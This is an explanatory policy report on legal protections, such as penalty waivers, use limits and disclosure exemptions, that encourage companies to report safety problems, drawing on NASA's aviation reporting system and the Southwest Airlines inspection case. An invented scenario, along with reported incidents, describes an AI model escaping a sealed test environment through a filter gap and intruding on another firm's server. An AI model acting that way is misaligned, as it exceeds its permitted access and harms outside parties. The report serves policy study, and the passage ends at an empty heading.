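# Legal protections that induce companies to share safety information with government

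## Why companies withhold safety information, and what the law can offer

Companies often learn that a product is dangerous well before any government does, because their engineers run the tests and read the fault logs, while officials mostly know what companies tell them. But if a company reports a fault, the agency may punish it, people harmed by the fault may sue, and competitors or journalists may obtain the information. Lawmakers in several fields have tried to reduce these risks by offering legal protection to companies that come forward.

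Two well-known schemes in the United States cover aviation and cybersecurity. A pilot who reports a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, can avoid a penalty for it. Congress used the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) to protect firms from lawsuits over sharing signs of a cyberattack.

The same problem now arises with advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that unclear law on what they may share makes this worse. The mechanism is plausible, although the Forum gives no figures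 for it and its members would gain from new protections.

### The AI institutes

The most likely recipients of safety information are AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). NIST now uses a third name, as shown on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, where it describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and says it makes voluntary agreements with developers.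 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and the center has since renegotiated both, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations and that evaluators from across government may take part. The center has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

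Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is much larger. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government. According to its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it is not a regulator and is not responsible for companies' decisions to release models. Its access to unreleased models depends on goodwill because it has no legal power to compel companies to share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That goodwill came under strain in September 2026, amid reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka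 Narayan, said that testing of the latest models was under way, but he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent such access is (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will hear of incidents.

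### An invented example

In this invented case, Alder, an AI developer, is testing an unreleased model in a sealed environment, a group of computers that should have no internet access. The model finds a gap in the network filter, leaves the environment and enters a server that belongs to Brook, an unrelated hosting firm. Alder's engineers notice the next morning and stop the test, but Brook remains unaware. Three weeks earlier, one of the engineers had emailed her manager about this gap, and nobody had fixed it. Alder's lawyers investigate and write a memorandum on how much trouble the company is in. Alder must now decide whether to tell the AI institute.

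Similar incidents have happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (October 2026). The Commons committee also lists escapes from test environments among recent incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic came forward, so fear of the consequences does not always stop companies from reporting. Alder's position is harder because the email shows that somebody at the company had foreseen the accident.

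### What Alder risks by telling

The first danger is enforcement. Neither institute can fine Alder, but each belongs to a government with agencies that can punish it. A prosecutor concerned with unauthorized access to computers might ask to see the report. In Washington, testers and enforcers have close ties. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October 2026. The group's 120-day remit includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

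Brook could also sue once it learns of the intrusion, and the email would be its best evidence. The report itself could lead to another suit. To explain what happened, Alder would have to hand over logs that may contain data belonging to Brook's customers, and Brook or those customers could sue over the disclosure.

A company's report could also become public, because the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records. A journalist who asked CAISI for its files on escaped models might receive Alder's report. Brook would then read about the intrusion in the news, and competitors would learn how Alder builds its test environments and what its unreleased model can do. Alder could not reverse that loss, because the law protects a trade secret only while the information stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so.

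If Alder attaches the lawyers' memorandum to its report, Brook may be able to demand a copy. Courts do not normally let an opponent read what a client and its lawyer wrote to each other in confidence, a protection called privilege. But a client who shows such a document to an outsider usually gives up the privilege, sometimes toward everyone. The engineer's email was probably never privileged, because she wrote it to her manager and was not asking a lawyer for advice, so Brook could obtain it in a lawsuit whether or not Alder ever spoke to the institute.

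Finally, Alder's rivals may have the same gap in their own filters and would benefit from a warning. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may arrange among themselves, so a meeting where rivals compare unreleased models, and perhaps agree to delay them, could look like a cartel. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that competition law and intellectual property concerns limit sharing between firms, and it suggested the institute as a trusted go-between. The Frontier Model Forum's members have a private agreement, dated March 2025, to share information only on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security. The agreement binds only the companies that signed it, so it does not prevent Brook, a prosecutor or an antitrust agency from acting.

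### Which protection answers which risk

Lawmakers have a tool for each of these risks, and each tool leaves something uncovered.

| Risk to Alder | Protection | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| An agency punishes Alder for the escape | **Penalty waiver**: a promise not to punish a violation that the reporter has disclosed | The finding of a violation may still stand, and Brook may point to it |
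| An agency or Brook uses the report against Alder | **Use limit**: a rule that no one may use disclosed information to regulate, prosecute or sue the discloser | The same facts from another source, such as the email |
| Brook or its customers sue over the handover of logs | **Liability shield**: a rule that no one may sue a company for the act of sharing information | Brook's suit over the intrusion |
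| FOIA release, and with it the loss of trade secrets | **Disclosure exemption**: a rule that lets or makes an agency refuse to release a record to the public | Leaks, and circulation inside government |
| Loss of lawyer-client privilege | **No-waiver-of-privilege rule**: showing a document to the government does not end the privilege | Facts and ordinary emails, which were never privileged |
| Antitrust trouble after a warning to rivals | **Antitrust exemption**: competitors may exchange specified information without breaking antitrust law | Anything beyond that information, such as a joint delay |

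Alder would want both a penalty waiver and a use limit, because they protect it in different ways. Under a waiver, the agency may conclude from the report that Alder broke a rule and put that conclusion on record, but it imposes no penalty. Under a use limit, the agency cannot build a case on the report, but it may still punish Alder in full if Brook or a departing employee supplies the same facts.

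A promise of protection also has to come from a body with the power to keep it. An institute that cannot impose fines cannot waive them, so a penalty waiver has to come from the enforcing agency or the legislature. Rules on privilege or lawsuits likewise have to come from a body that can bind courts. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of this already exists in American practice. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

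### Protecting the report and excusing the event

Underlying liability is legal responsibility for the event that a report describes, here the intrusion into Brook's server. None of the six protections removes it. The liability shield sounds as if it would, but in CISA 2015, for instance, the shield bars suits "for the sharing or receipt of a cyber threat indicator" (U.S. Code, *Protection from liability*, 2024), which does not include suits over a break-in.

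The law has good reason to protect the act of sharing without excusing the intrusion. If it did both, Brook would bear the losses from Alder's mistake, and a developer that had ignored a known flaw could gain immunity by filing a report. Protecting the act of sharing removes only claims that would not have arisen if Alder had kept quiet.

This narrower protection may not change Alder's decision. Suppose, for illustration, that Brook's claim over the intrusion is worth $20 million and Brook has a one-in-four chance of discovering the intrusion unaided. Silence then costs Alder an expected $5 million. If a report to the institute is certain to reach Brook, reporting costs Alder $20 million, plus perhaps $1 million for a suit over the logs. A liability shield removes only the $1 million, so reporting would still cost Alder $15 million more than silence.

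A disclosure exemption instead affects the victim's odds of finding out. If the institute keeps the report secret, Brook's chance of finding out stays at one in four, and reporting leaves Alder no worse off than silence. But Brook then keeps running a server that someone else's AI model has entered, while a government body knows and has not warned it. Secrecy can therefore do more than the shield to make disclosure attractive, but the victim bears the harm.

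Lawmakers can also penalize concealment. If Alder faced an extra $60 million penalty whenever a hidden intrusion came to light, the expected cost of silence would rise to $20 million, without anyone having to excuse Alder from liability. This approach requires a legal duty to report and a definition of what Alder must report.

### Information sharing and incident reporting

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. It uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. These reports normally go only from company to government, usually because a law or an agreement requires them.

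In Alder's story, the engineer's warning about the filter is the sort of information that developers might routinely share with an institute or with each other. The escape into Brook's server is an incident, and Alder would have to report it if a law defined it as one and named a recipient. In Britain, the Commons committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

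When sharing is voluntary, legal protection has to give Alder a reason to share anything. When the law requires a report, Alder will file something, and protection affects how much it adds to the minimum. The institute might receive only one paragraph stating that a model left its environment, or it might also receive the logs and the email.

The Forum wants the voluntary and mandatory channels kept separate. It argues that near misses and early warnings suit voluntary channels better, and that companies will limit what they share if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. The Forum has a stake in this, since it runs a sharing scheme and, according to its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, takes no part in mandatory reporting. The incentive it describes is real, but separate channels also give companies an incentive to use the voluntary one to avoid mandatory reporting.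 Alder, for example, could call the escape a near miss, disclose it through the protected voluntary channel and treat the matter as closed. A law that keeps the channels separate would therefore also need to provide that a voluntary disclosure does not satisfy a duty to report.

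## Waiving penalties for individuals: NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Since April 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have used ASRS to voluntarily tell the government about hazards and mistakes, including their own breaches of the rules. The system grew out of an airliner crash that followed an almost identical near miss at another airline.

### A crash, a failed program and a new receiver

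On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

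Before NASA's system, the FAA ran its own program for reports of near midair collisions from 1968 to 1971 and promised immunity to people who reported. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency gave up the program. Participants also became convinced that the FAA had manipulated their data or left some of it out.

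In April 1975 the FAA tried again. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), anyone who had taken part in a violation could send the agency a written report within five calendar days, and the FAA would then waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or willful misconduct. Reports went to FAA headquarters on a form that asked for a name and signature. The agency would protect the reporter's anonymity only on written request, and only as far as the law allowed.

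That same month the Secretary's Task Force on the FAA Safety Mission (1975), a panel the transportation secretary had set up to review the FAA, commended the agency for reviving no-fault reporting. But the panel also wrote that an agency that monitors and evaluates people has to keep its distance from them, and that such a relationship almost always carries a fear of punishment. Most aviation organizations opposed the new program, and few reports arrived.

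The FAA then asked NASA, which could neither license nor punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while directing ASRS, attributes the change to the industry's misgivings about letting a regulator collect such sensitive material. It adds that NASA wanted the data for its own research on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began taking reports on April 15, 1976. Pilots' and controllers' organizations agreed to recommend the system after the FAA accepted that the database would not identify individual airlines or the make and model of aircraft.

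The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA's system opened, according to congressional testimony cited by Eisenbraun, who takes the jump as apparent confirmation that immunity mattered. But the FAA's own program had already offered immunity on nearly the same terms. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), the waiver still covered everyone involved and the five-day limit still applied, although a person who notified NASA within five days now had fifteen days to finish the report. The bigger change was that NASA received the reports instead of the FAA. The comparison is imperfect, because NASA also routinely removed names and the organizations now urged their members to take part. Even so, few people had responded to the FAA's waiver while the FAA both enforced the rules and collected the reports.

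### What happens to a report

In a hypothetical case, Vega, a first officer at an airline, enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot. Her aircraft descends 800 feet below the altitude the controller assigned before she notices and climbs back. Nobody is hurt, but she has broken a rule.

Vega fills in NASA's form, online or on paper, and puts her name and contact details on an identification strip at the top. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report. If a report contains urgent safety information, NASA removes the names and quickly passes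 the content to the FAA and anyone else who needs it.

Vega's report fits none of these categories. If her captain has also filed a report, the analysts combine the two accounts into one record. NASA wants her name so that an analyst can call her with questions. In 1979 about 16% of reports led to a call, and analysts reached about 70% of the people they tried. Few reporters seem to have minded giving their names. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976), the first quarterly report on the system, found that over 99% had identified themselves.

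NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to Vega as her receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts delete whatever else might identify her or anyone she mentions, including the names of companies and aircraft. They select some reports for detailed coding and put those in a public database. Finally, NASA destroys the originals, after which it can no longer tell the FAA who wrote a report. Deleting these details protects reporters partly because thousands of people report each month, so an anonymous account of a missed altitude could have come from almost any crew.

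When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. In the 1970s, air traffic controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a heading over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

NASA cannot order a repair, so an alert's value depends on how its recipients respond. NASA sent out 130 alert bulletins in the first three months, and Billings and colleagues counted 108 replies by mid-August 1976. Seventy replies reported some action, but in 19 of those the work was already under way when the bulletin arrived. That leaves about 50 cases in three months where the bulletin may have led to a fix. Another 27 replies reported that the bulletin was wrong, contained too little information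 to investigate or pointed to no real problem.

### How far NASA is separate from the FAA

NASA does not need the FAA's permission to hold the reports, but the FAA funds ASRS, and only the FAA can waive a pilot's penalty. In its current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to seek any report or any information that might identify the people in it, and NASA will not release either to the FAA. The FAA also writes that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management.

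NASA does not let ASRS analysts, researchers or managers hold continuing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organizations. An advisory committee that includes FAA and aviation industry members oversees the system's performance but has no right to see the raw reports.

Because NASA collects the reports instead of the FAA, it can publish findings that the FAA dislikes. Eisenbraun quotes a 1979 magazine editorial that described the FAA as "steaming" over an ASRS study that contradicted the agency's projections of near midair collisions. If the FAA had collected the reports itself, it would have had a motive to shelve that study.

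### The use limit and the penalty waiver

Vega's report gives her both a use limit and a penalty waiver.

The use limit, section 91.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits the FAA from using an ASRS report "(or information derived therefrom)" in any enforcement action, except where the information concerns an accident or a crime. Read literally, the phrase in parentheses bars an investigator from using the report as a lead to pull the radar record of Vega's flight and then building a case on the radar alone. Such a case is unlikely anyway because NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA adopted the regulation in 1979. Before then, it had made the promise only in its circular and its agreement with NASA.

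But a controller may have watched Vega's aircraft descend and told the FAA. The agency then has its own evidence, and the use limit gives her no help. The FAA can investigate and formally find that she broke the rule. At that point Vega produces her stamped strip, and under the penalty waiver the agency imposes neither a fine nor a suspension of her certificate, the FAA's word for a license. The current circular sets four conditions:

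- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action under section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
- The FAA has not found, in any earlier enforcement action, that the person violated aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
- The person proves that she completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within ten days. The ten days run from the violation, or from the date when she became aware of it or should have become aware.

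Vega probably meets all of them. If the FAA concluded that she did not know how to operate the autopilot, however, she could lose her certificate despite the report, presumably because suspending an incompetent pilot is meant to protect passengers rather than to punish. Because of the finding against her, she also cannot use the waiver again for five years, so a second honest mistake could lead to a suspension even if she reports it promptly. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate FAA program.

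The two protections also differ in legal strength. The use limit is a regulation, while the waiver is a policy in an advisory circular that, in the FAA's words, lacks "the force and effect of law". Reynard thought a successful reporting system could conceivably start without a waiver, but he called the use limit essential.

### A deliberate violation, a late report and an accident

Suppose a captain reaches the lowest height to which he may descend without seeing the runway, cannot see it, and deliberately continues down. In 1976, the FAA listed this as an example of serious misconduct. He lands safely and files a report the same day. He fails the first condition, so the FAA may punish him in full if it learns of the descent from someone else. But he has not reported an accident, so unless his conduct was a crime, NASA will still remove his name and the FAA still may not use his report. Reporting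 therefore does not add to his risk of punishment, but his only benefit from it is the satisfaction of warning others.

Filing late has a similar effect. If Vega files on the fifteenth day, she loses the waiver, but the FAA still can't use her report against her, because section 91.25 has no deadline. Whether a report is late depends on when the ten days began. A private pilot who strays into restricted airspace may learn of it only from an FAA letter two weeks later. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, from the 1990s, the ten days ran only from the violation, so he would have missed the deadline before he knew of it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2011) already let the ten days run from when the pilot learned of the violation. He can now file within ten days of the letter, unless the FAA shows that a careful pilot would have noticed sooner. He must prove when he filed,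 and the strip is his evidence.

An accident removes both protections. If turbulence during Vega's unauthorized descent seriously injures a flight attendant, NASA must pass on Vega's report with her name attached, and the FAA may use it. Vega would have been better off not filing with NASA, although she would still have had to make any report that other rules require. NASA tells people not to send it accident reports, as did the original form. Twelve people sent them anyway in the first three months, and NASA forwarded all twelve. Reynard says NASA does this because ASRS staff cannot put themselves above the law by withholding information about accidents and crimes. He adds that NASA tells the people who filed what has happened to their reports.

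Because ASRS excludes accidents, it also avoids most of the problem of underlying liability. Reynard points out that the vast majority of incidents give nobody grounds for a claim, so reporters have little to fear from lawsuits. In Alder's case, the model harmed an outsider when it entered Brook's server, which would make the event more like an accident than a near miss. ASRS therefore offers a tested way to handle the engineer's warning about the faulty filter, but it is much less useful for the escape that followed.

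### The fight over the waiver in 1979

Until 1979, the waiver was broader, and a single timely report protected everyone involved in an event. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed. If one did, the FAA ended its investigation, and if the FAA missed the deadline, the waiver applied anyway. NASA kept a temporary record of the date, place and type of each incident, without names, to answer these requests.

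On March 16, 1979, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish what he called "blanket immunity". He proposed to keep NASA's confidentiality but end the waiver, so that a pilot whose violation others had witnessed would face the usual penalties. Bond told a House subcommittee that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the immunity had prevented another 116. Enforcement against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22% while traffic grew. He said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they thought they might have come close to a violation. He also argued that losing the program would matter little, since the FAA's regional directors agreed that it had told them nothing significant that they did not already know.

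John Burton, the subcommittee's chairman, disputed the enforcement figures. He calculated that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA within 45 days, and attributed another 40% to faults in the agency's equipment or procedures. The 28% supports him less than it seems to, because the deadline existed only as part of the waiver. ASRS managers had a better argument. They examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175, of which 21 concerned conduct the waiver did not cover.

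Bond's figures and the managers' are compatible. By Bond's count, the waiver blocked about a quarter of the cases that the FAA would otherwise have completed against airline pilots, who knew the system well. The managers counted all queries, many of which would never have led to a penalty. So the waiver probably had a substantial effect on enforcement against airline pilots and a small one elsewhere.

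Bond's opponents also pointed to the near-collision program, which had collapsed after the FAA withdrew immunity. That example only partly supports their case, because the FAA itself had run the program and no independent body shielded reporters' names. Bond may have been right that anonymity would have been enough, but many pilots and controllers did not believe the FAA would respect the distinction. At the hearing in April, weeks after the announcement, witnesses still spoke as though the agency could build cases from their reports.

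After the hearing, Bond agreed to work out a compromise with the system's advisory subcommittee, and new rules took effect on July 1, 1979. The waiver now protected only people who could prove they had filed a report, and they had ten days to file instead of five. Reporters could not claim it if they had committed an earlier violation since the FAA's program began in 1975. The agency later shortened that period to five years. The FAA would also finish its investigations and could record a violation even when it waived the penalty. In return, the industry got the use limit as a regulation. Reynard reports a general view that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program.

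### What the number of reports can show

Reporting continued to grow after the waiver narrowed. For the 1990s the table uses *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

| Period | Reports to ASRS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 to July 14, 1976 | 1,464 | Billings and colleagues |
| Late 1970s | More than 5,000 a year | Eisenbraun |
| 1997 | About 32,000 a year | *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* |
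| 2014 | 90,100 | NASA |
| 2019 | 107,879 | NASA |
| 2020 | 65,656 | NASA |
| 2023 | 106,087 | NASA |

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a government body for decades if it keeps their names secret and they face limited penalties. In 1979 about 70% of the reports concerned human error, which investigators struggle to learn about in any other way.

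The reports are much weaker evidence of how safe flying is, or of how much the waiver contributes, because people choose whether to report. The FAA acknowledges that some people have never heard of the system, that others report only events they consider serious, and that some report to reduce their own culpability. In February 2026 airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and mechanics sent 260, which does not necessarily mean that mechanics make fewer mistakes.

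The mix of reporters has also changed. Controllers sent about a third of the reports between mid-April and mid-July 1976. In March 1996 they sent 83 out of 2,568, according to NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996). The number of reports from controllers fell even as the total grew, and the figures do not show why. The fall came before October 1996, when the FAA circular that excludes controllers from the waiver took effect, so the circular cannot explain it.

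The number of reports also isn't adjusted for the amount of flying. NASA (2021) attributed the 39% drop in 2020 to the fall in flying during the pandemic, which was unrelated to trust in the system or how often people made mistakes. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture (AVweb, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*), but more flights, more errors or an easier online form could have produced the same rise. Separating these explanations would require at least a rate, such as reports per 100,000 flights, and even a rate would combine how often people make mistakes with how often they report them.

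Reports also outnumber events. Eisenbraun predicted in 1980 that the narrower waiver would lead several people to report the same incident, since each now needed their own receipt. Organizations can also send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems. Part of the long rise in reports may therefore reflect duplicate accounts and automatic transfers.

ASRS's effect on safety is even harder to measure. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts and credits the system with contributing to several reforms, including a 1981 rule on keeping the cockpit free of distractions, but it acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that were prevented. Removing names also makes reports harder to verify, because once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, researchers cannot go back to the reporter to check the account.

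### A protection for people with licenses

ASRS lets a pilot admit a mistake with little risk to her career. The FAA wrote the waiver's conditions for individuals, based on whether the person acted deliberately, is competent and has a clean record. The pilot's airline gets no waiver from her report. If she entered the wrong altitude because the airline had given its crews a faulty checklist, the FAA could still penalize the airline using evidence from other sources. NASA would also delete the airline's name before anyone outside ASRS could read about the checklist.

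Airlines that want leniency for their own violations have to disclose them to the FAA directly, under a separate program. An AI reporting system modeled closely on ASRS would likewise protect individuals but not companies. Alder's engineer could safely report the gap in the filter, but Alder, which holds the logs and decides whether to share them, would have no more reason to do so than before.

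## Waiving penalties for companies: airline self-disclosure and the Southwest case

Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that finds it has broken a rule, tells the FAA promptly and fixes the cause pays no fine. The FAA set out the idea in a 1992 circular and revised it slightly in 1998, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*. Unlike ASRS reports, which go to NASA, these disclosures go to the FAA inspectors who oversee the airline, and those inspectors decide whether it qualifies for the waiver.

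### How a company earns the waiver

Airlines, charter operators, repair stations and flight schools can all use the program, and aircraft manufacturers have a separate one. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), a report has to meet five conditions:

- The company told the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the FAA learned of it by other means.
- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
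- The violation does not raise reasonable doubt about whether the company is qualified.
- The company stopped the violation immediately, to the FAA's satisfaction.
- The company has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix": a set of corrective steps to prevent a repeat, with a schedule and a final self-audit.

Suppose an airline discovers that three of its aircraft have missed a landing-gear check. It takes them out of service and, within 24 hours, notifies its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees that part of its operations. If the inspector accepts the disclosure, a manager in the same office must also approve it. The airline then has 10 business days to send a written report on the root causes and the planned fix, or 30 calendar days if it needs more time to work out the fix. Once the airline has made the changes and audited the result, the inspector and the manager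 close the case, and the FAA takes no action against the airline.

The FAA ordinarily refuses a disclosure that a company makes during an FAA investigation, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident or incident. It decides case by case whether to accept a disclosure of a repeat violation.

Companies get a penalty waiver but no limit on how the FAA can use their reports. If the FAA rejects a disclosure for failing the conditions, it may use the entire report as evidence against the company. Unlike a pilot who files late with NASA, an airline that files late may therefore give the FAA evidence to use against it.

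### Reports from employees

Airline employees can report safety problems through the Aviation Safety Action Program, which began at American Airlines in 1994. A committee representing the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union decides whether to accept each report and can recommend corrections. The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the program in 2009 and called it a "missed opportunity", according to AIN's *FAA industry safety program needs work, DOT says* (2009). The inspector general found that poor guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse, and urged the FAA to tell employees that the program was not an amnesty.

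The FAA may accept an airline's disclosure even after an employee's report has revealed the violation, which keeps the two programs from working against each other. Otherwise, the FAA would have learned of the violation "by other means", and the airline would lose its waiver. Airlines would then have a reason to discourage their staff from reporting.

### Keeping the reports from the public

Airlines also worried about FOIA. Some routinely analyzed data from their flight recorders and let FAA inspectors look at the results, but would not let them take copies away. Congress had already provided an answer in 1996, in section 40123 of Title 49 of the US Code. In its current form, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* bars the FAA from disclosing safety or security information that someone has provided voluntarily, if the agency's administrator finds that:

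- disclosure would inhibit people from providing that type of information, and receiving it helps the FAA do its safety and security work; and
- withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety and security responsibilities.

The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) implemented the law as Part 193 of the agency's regulations. The FAA usually designates a whole program as protected after public comment, so companies know before they report whether their information will be protected. In an urgent case it can skip the comment period, but the protection then normally covers only information submitted within 60 days. In a later order, the FAA (2006) designated company self-disclosures as protected.

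Despite this exemption, the FAA may release protected information to correct a continuing danger or for a criminal investigation, and must release it if a court orders it to. Other agencies can receive the information if they promise in writing to protect it. Part 193 protects only information submitted through the program, so if air traffic controllers report the same event, the FAA can release their account. Part 193 also does not limit the use of disclosures for enforcement.

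Critics of the 2001 rule argued that the public needs to see how the FAA responds to safety problems, and some wanted the agency to make reporting mandatory. The FAA replied that companies under a mandatory rule tend to report "exactly what is required and nothing more". It also denied that the 2001 rule would help the industry hide safety problems. Southwest Airlines made its disclosure about six months after the 2006 order, and the FAA's own inspectors revealed what went wrong.

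In 2024 Congress strengthened the secrecy protections by extending section 40123 to third parties that receive information from the FAA. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, protects employee reports and flight-recorder data unless the details that identify their source have been removed.

### Southwest's missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its hull at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks in the fuselage every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000.

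On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these checks on dozens of aircraft. The next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline. Southwest was required to ground the aircraft immediately, and the inspector was required to make sure it did. Instead, he encouraged the airline to file a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

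Southwest stated in its March 19 filing that it had stopped flying the aircraft, but it kept flying some of them until March 23. In *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, his testimony to a House committee as inspector general, Scovel (2008) reported that Southwest officials said the principal inspector had given them verbal permission to keep flying. The aircraft made 1,451 flights, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers, after the airline first notified the inspector. When Southwest checked all 46 aircraft, it found cracks in five. Some had flown for up to nine months after a check was due.

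The principal inspector accepted the disclosure and closed it within weeks. Southwest responded by counseling its staff on reviewing safety directives properly and adding one employee. The FAA did not obtain a list of the affected aircraft until November, so it could not check before then whether Southwest had reported them all. In March 2008, after the inspector general asked the airline to recheck its figures, Southwest found another aircraft that had missed the same inspection. By then the airline had disclosed eight violations of four directives since December 2006, and the FAA had accepted five of them into the program.

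Two FAA inspectors objected to how their office handled Southwest. One had raised concerns about the airline's compliance in 2003 and began urging a system-wide review in 2006. After one of the two spoke up about the disclosure, someone filed an anonymous complaint against him. The complaint was never substantiated, but the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months. The principal inspector, who admitted letting the flights continue, moved to another FAA office. An internal review had found in April 2007 that he was complicit, but the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November.

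In February 2008, the House transportation committee asked the inspector general to investigate. On March 6, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. It eventually settled for $7.5 million, according to AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million*. NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections* reported that Southwest also agreed to 13 additional safety requirements and would owe another $7.5 million if it did not meet them.

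### The airline's defense and the FAA's

Southwest's chief executive, Gary Kelly, called the fine unfair. In a statement from Southwest Airlines (2008), he said the company had found the problem, reported it voluntarily and agreed on the fix with the FAA. He also cited Boeing's view that the aircraft were never unsafe. But the FAA had warned in its directive that such cracks could cause the fuselage to separate, and Kelly did not mention that the disclosure had wrongly described the aircraft as grounded. His case was stronger on the FAA's promise, because Southwest had relied on an FAA official's approval and the agency proposed a record fine a year later anyway. Other airlines could reasonably have concluded that an inspector's acceptance offered little protection.

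The FAA admitted "serious lapses" by some individuals in its offices but defended the disclosure program as extremely valuable. The DOT Office of Inspector General supported self-disclosure in principle but thought the problem went beyond a few individuals. The program had the same weak controls everywhere, so the FAA could not be sure that Southwest was the only case. The review did not establish how many others there were.

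### What failed

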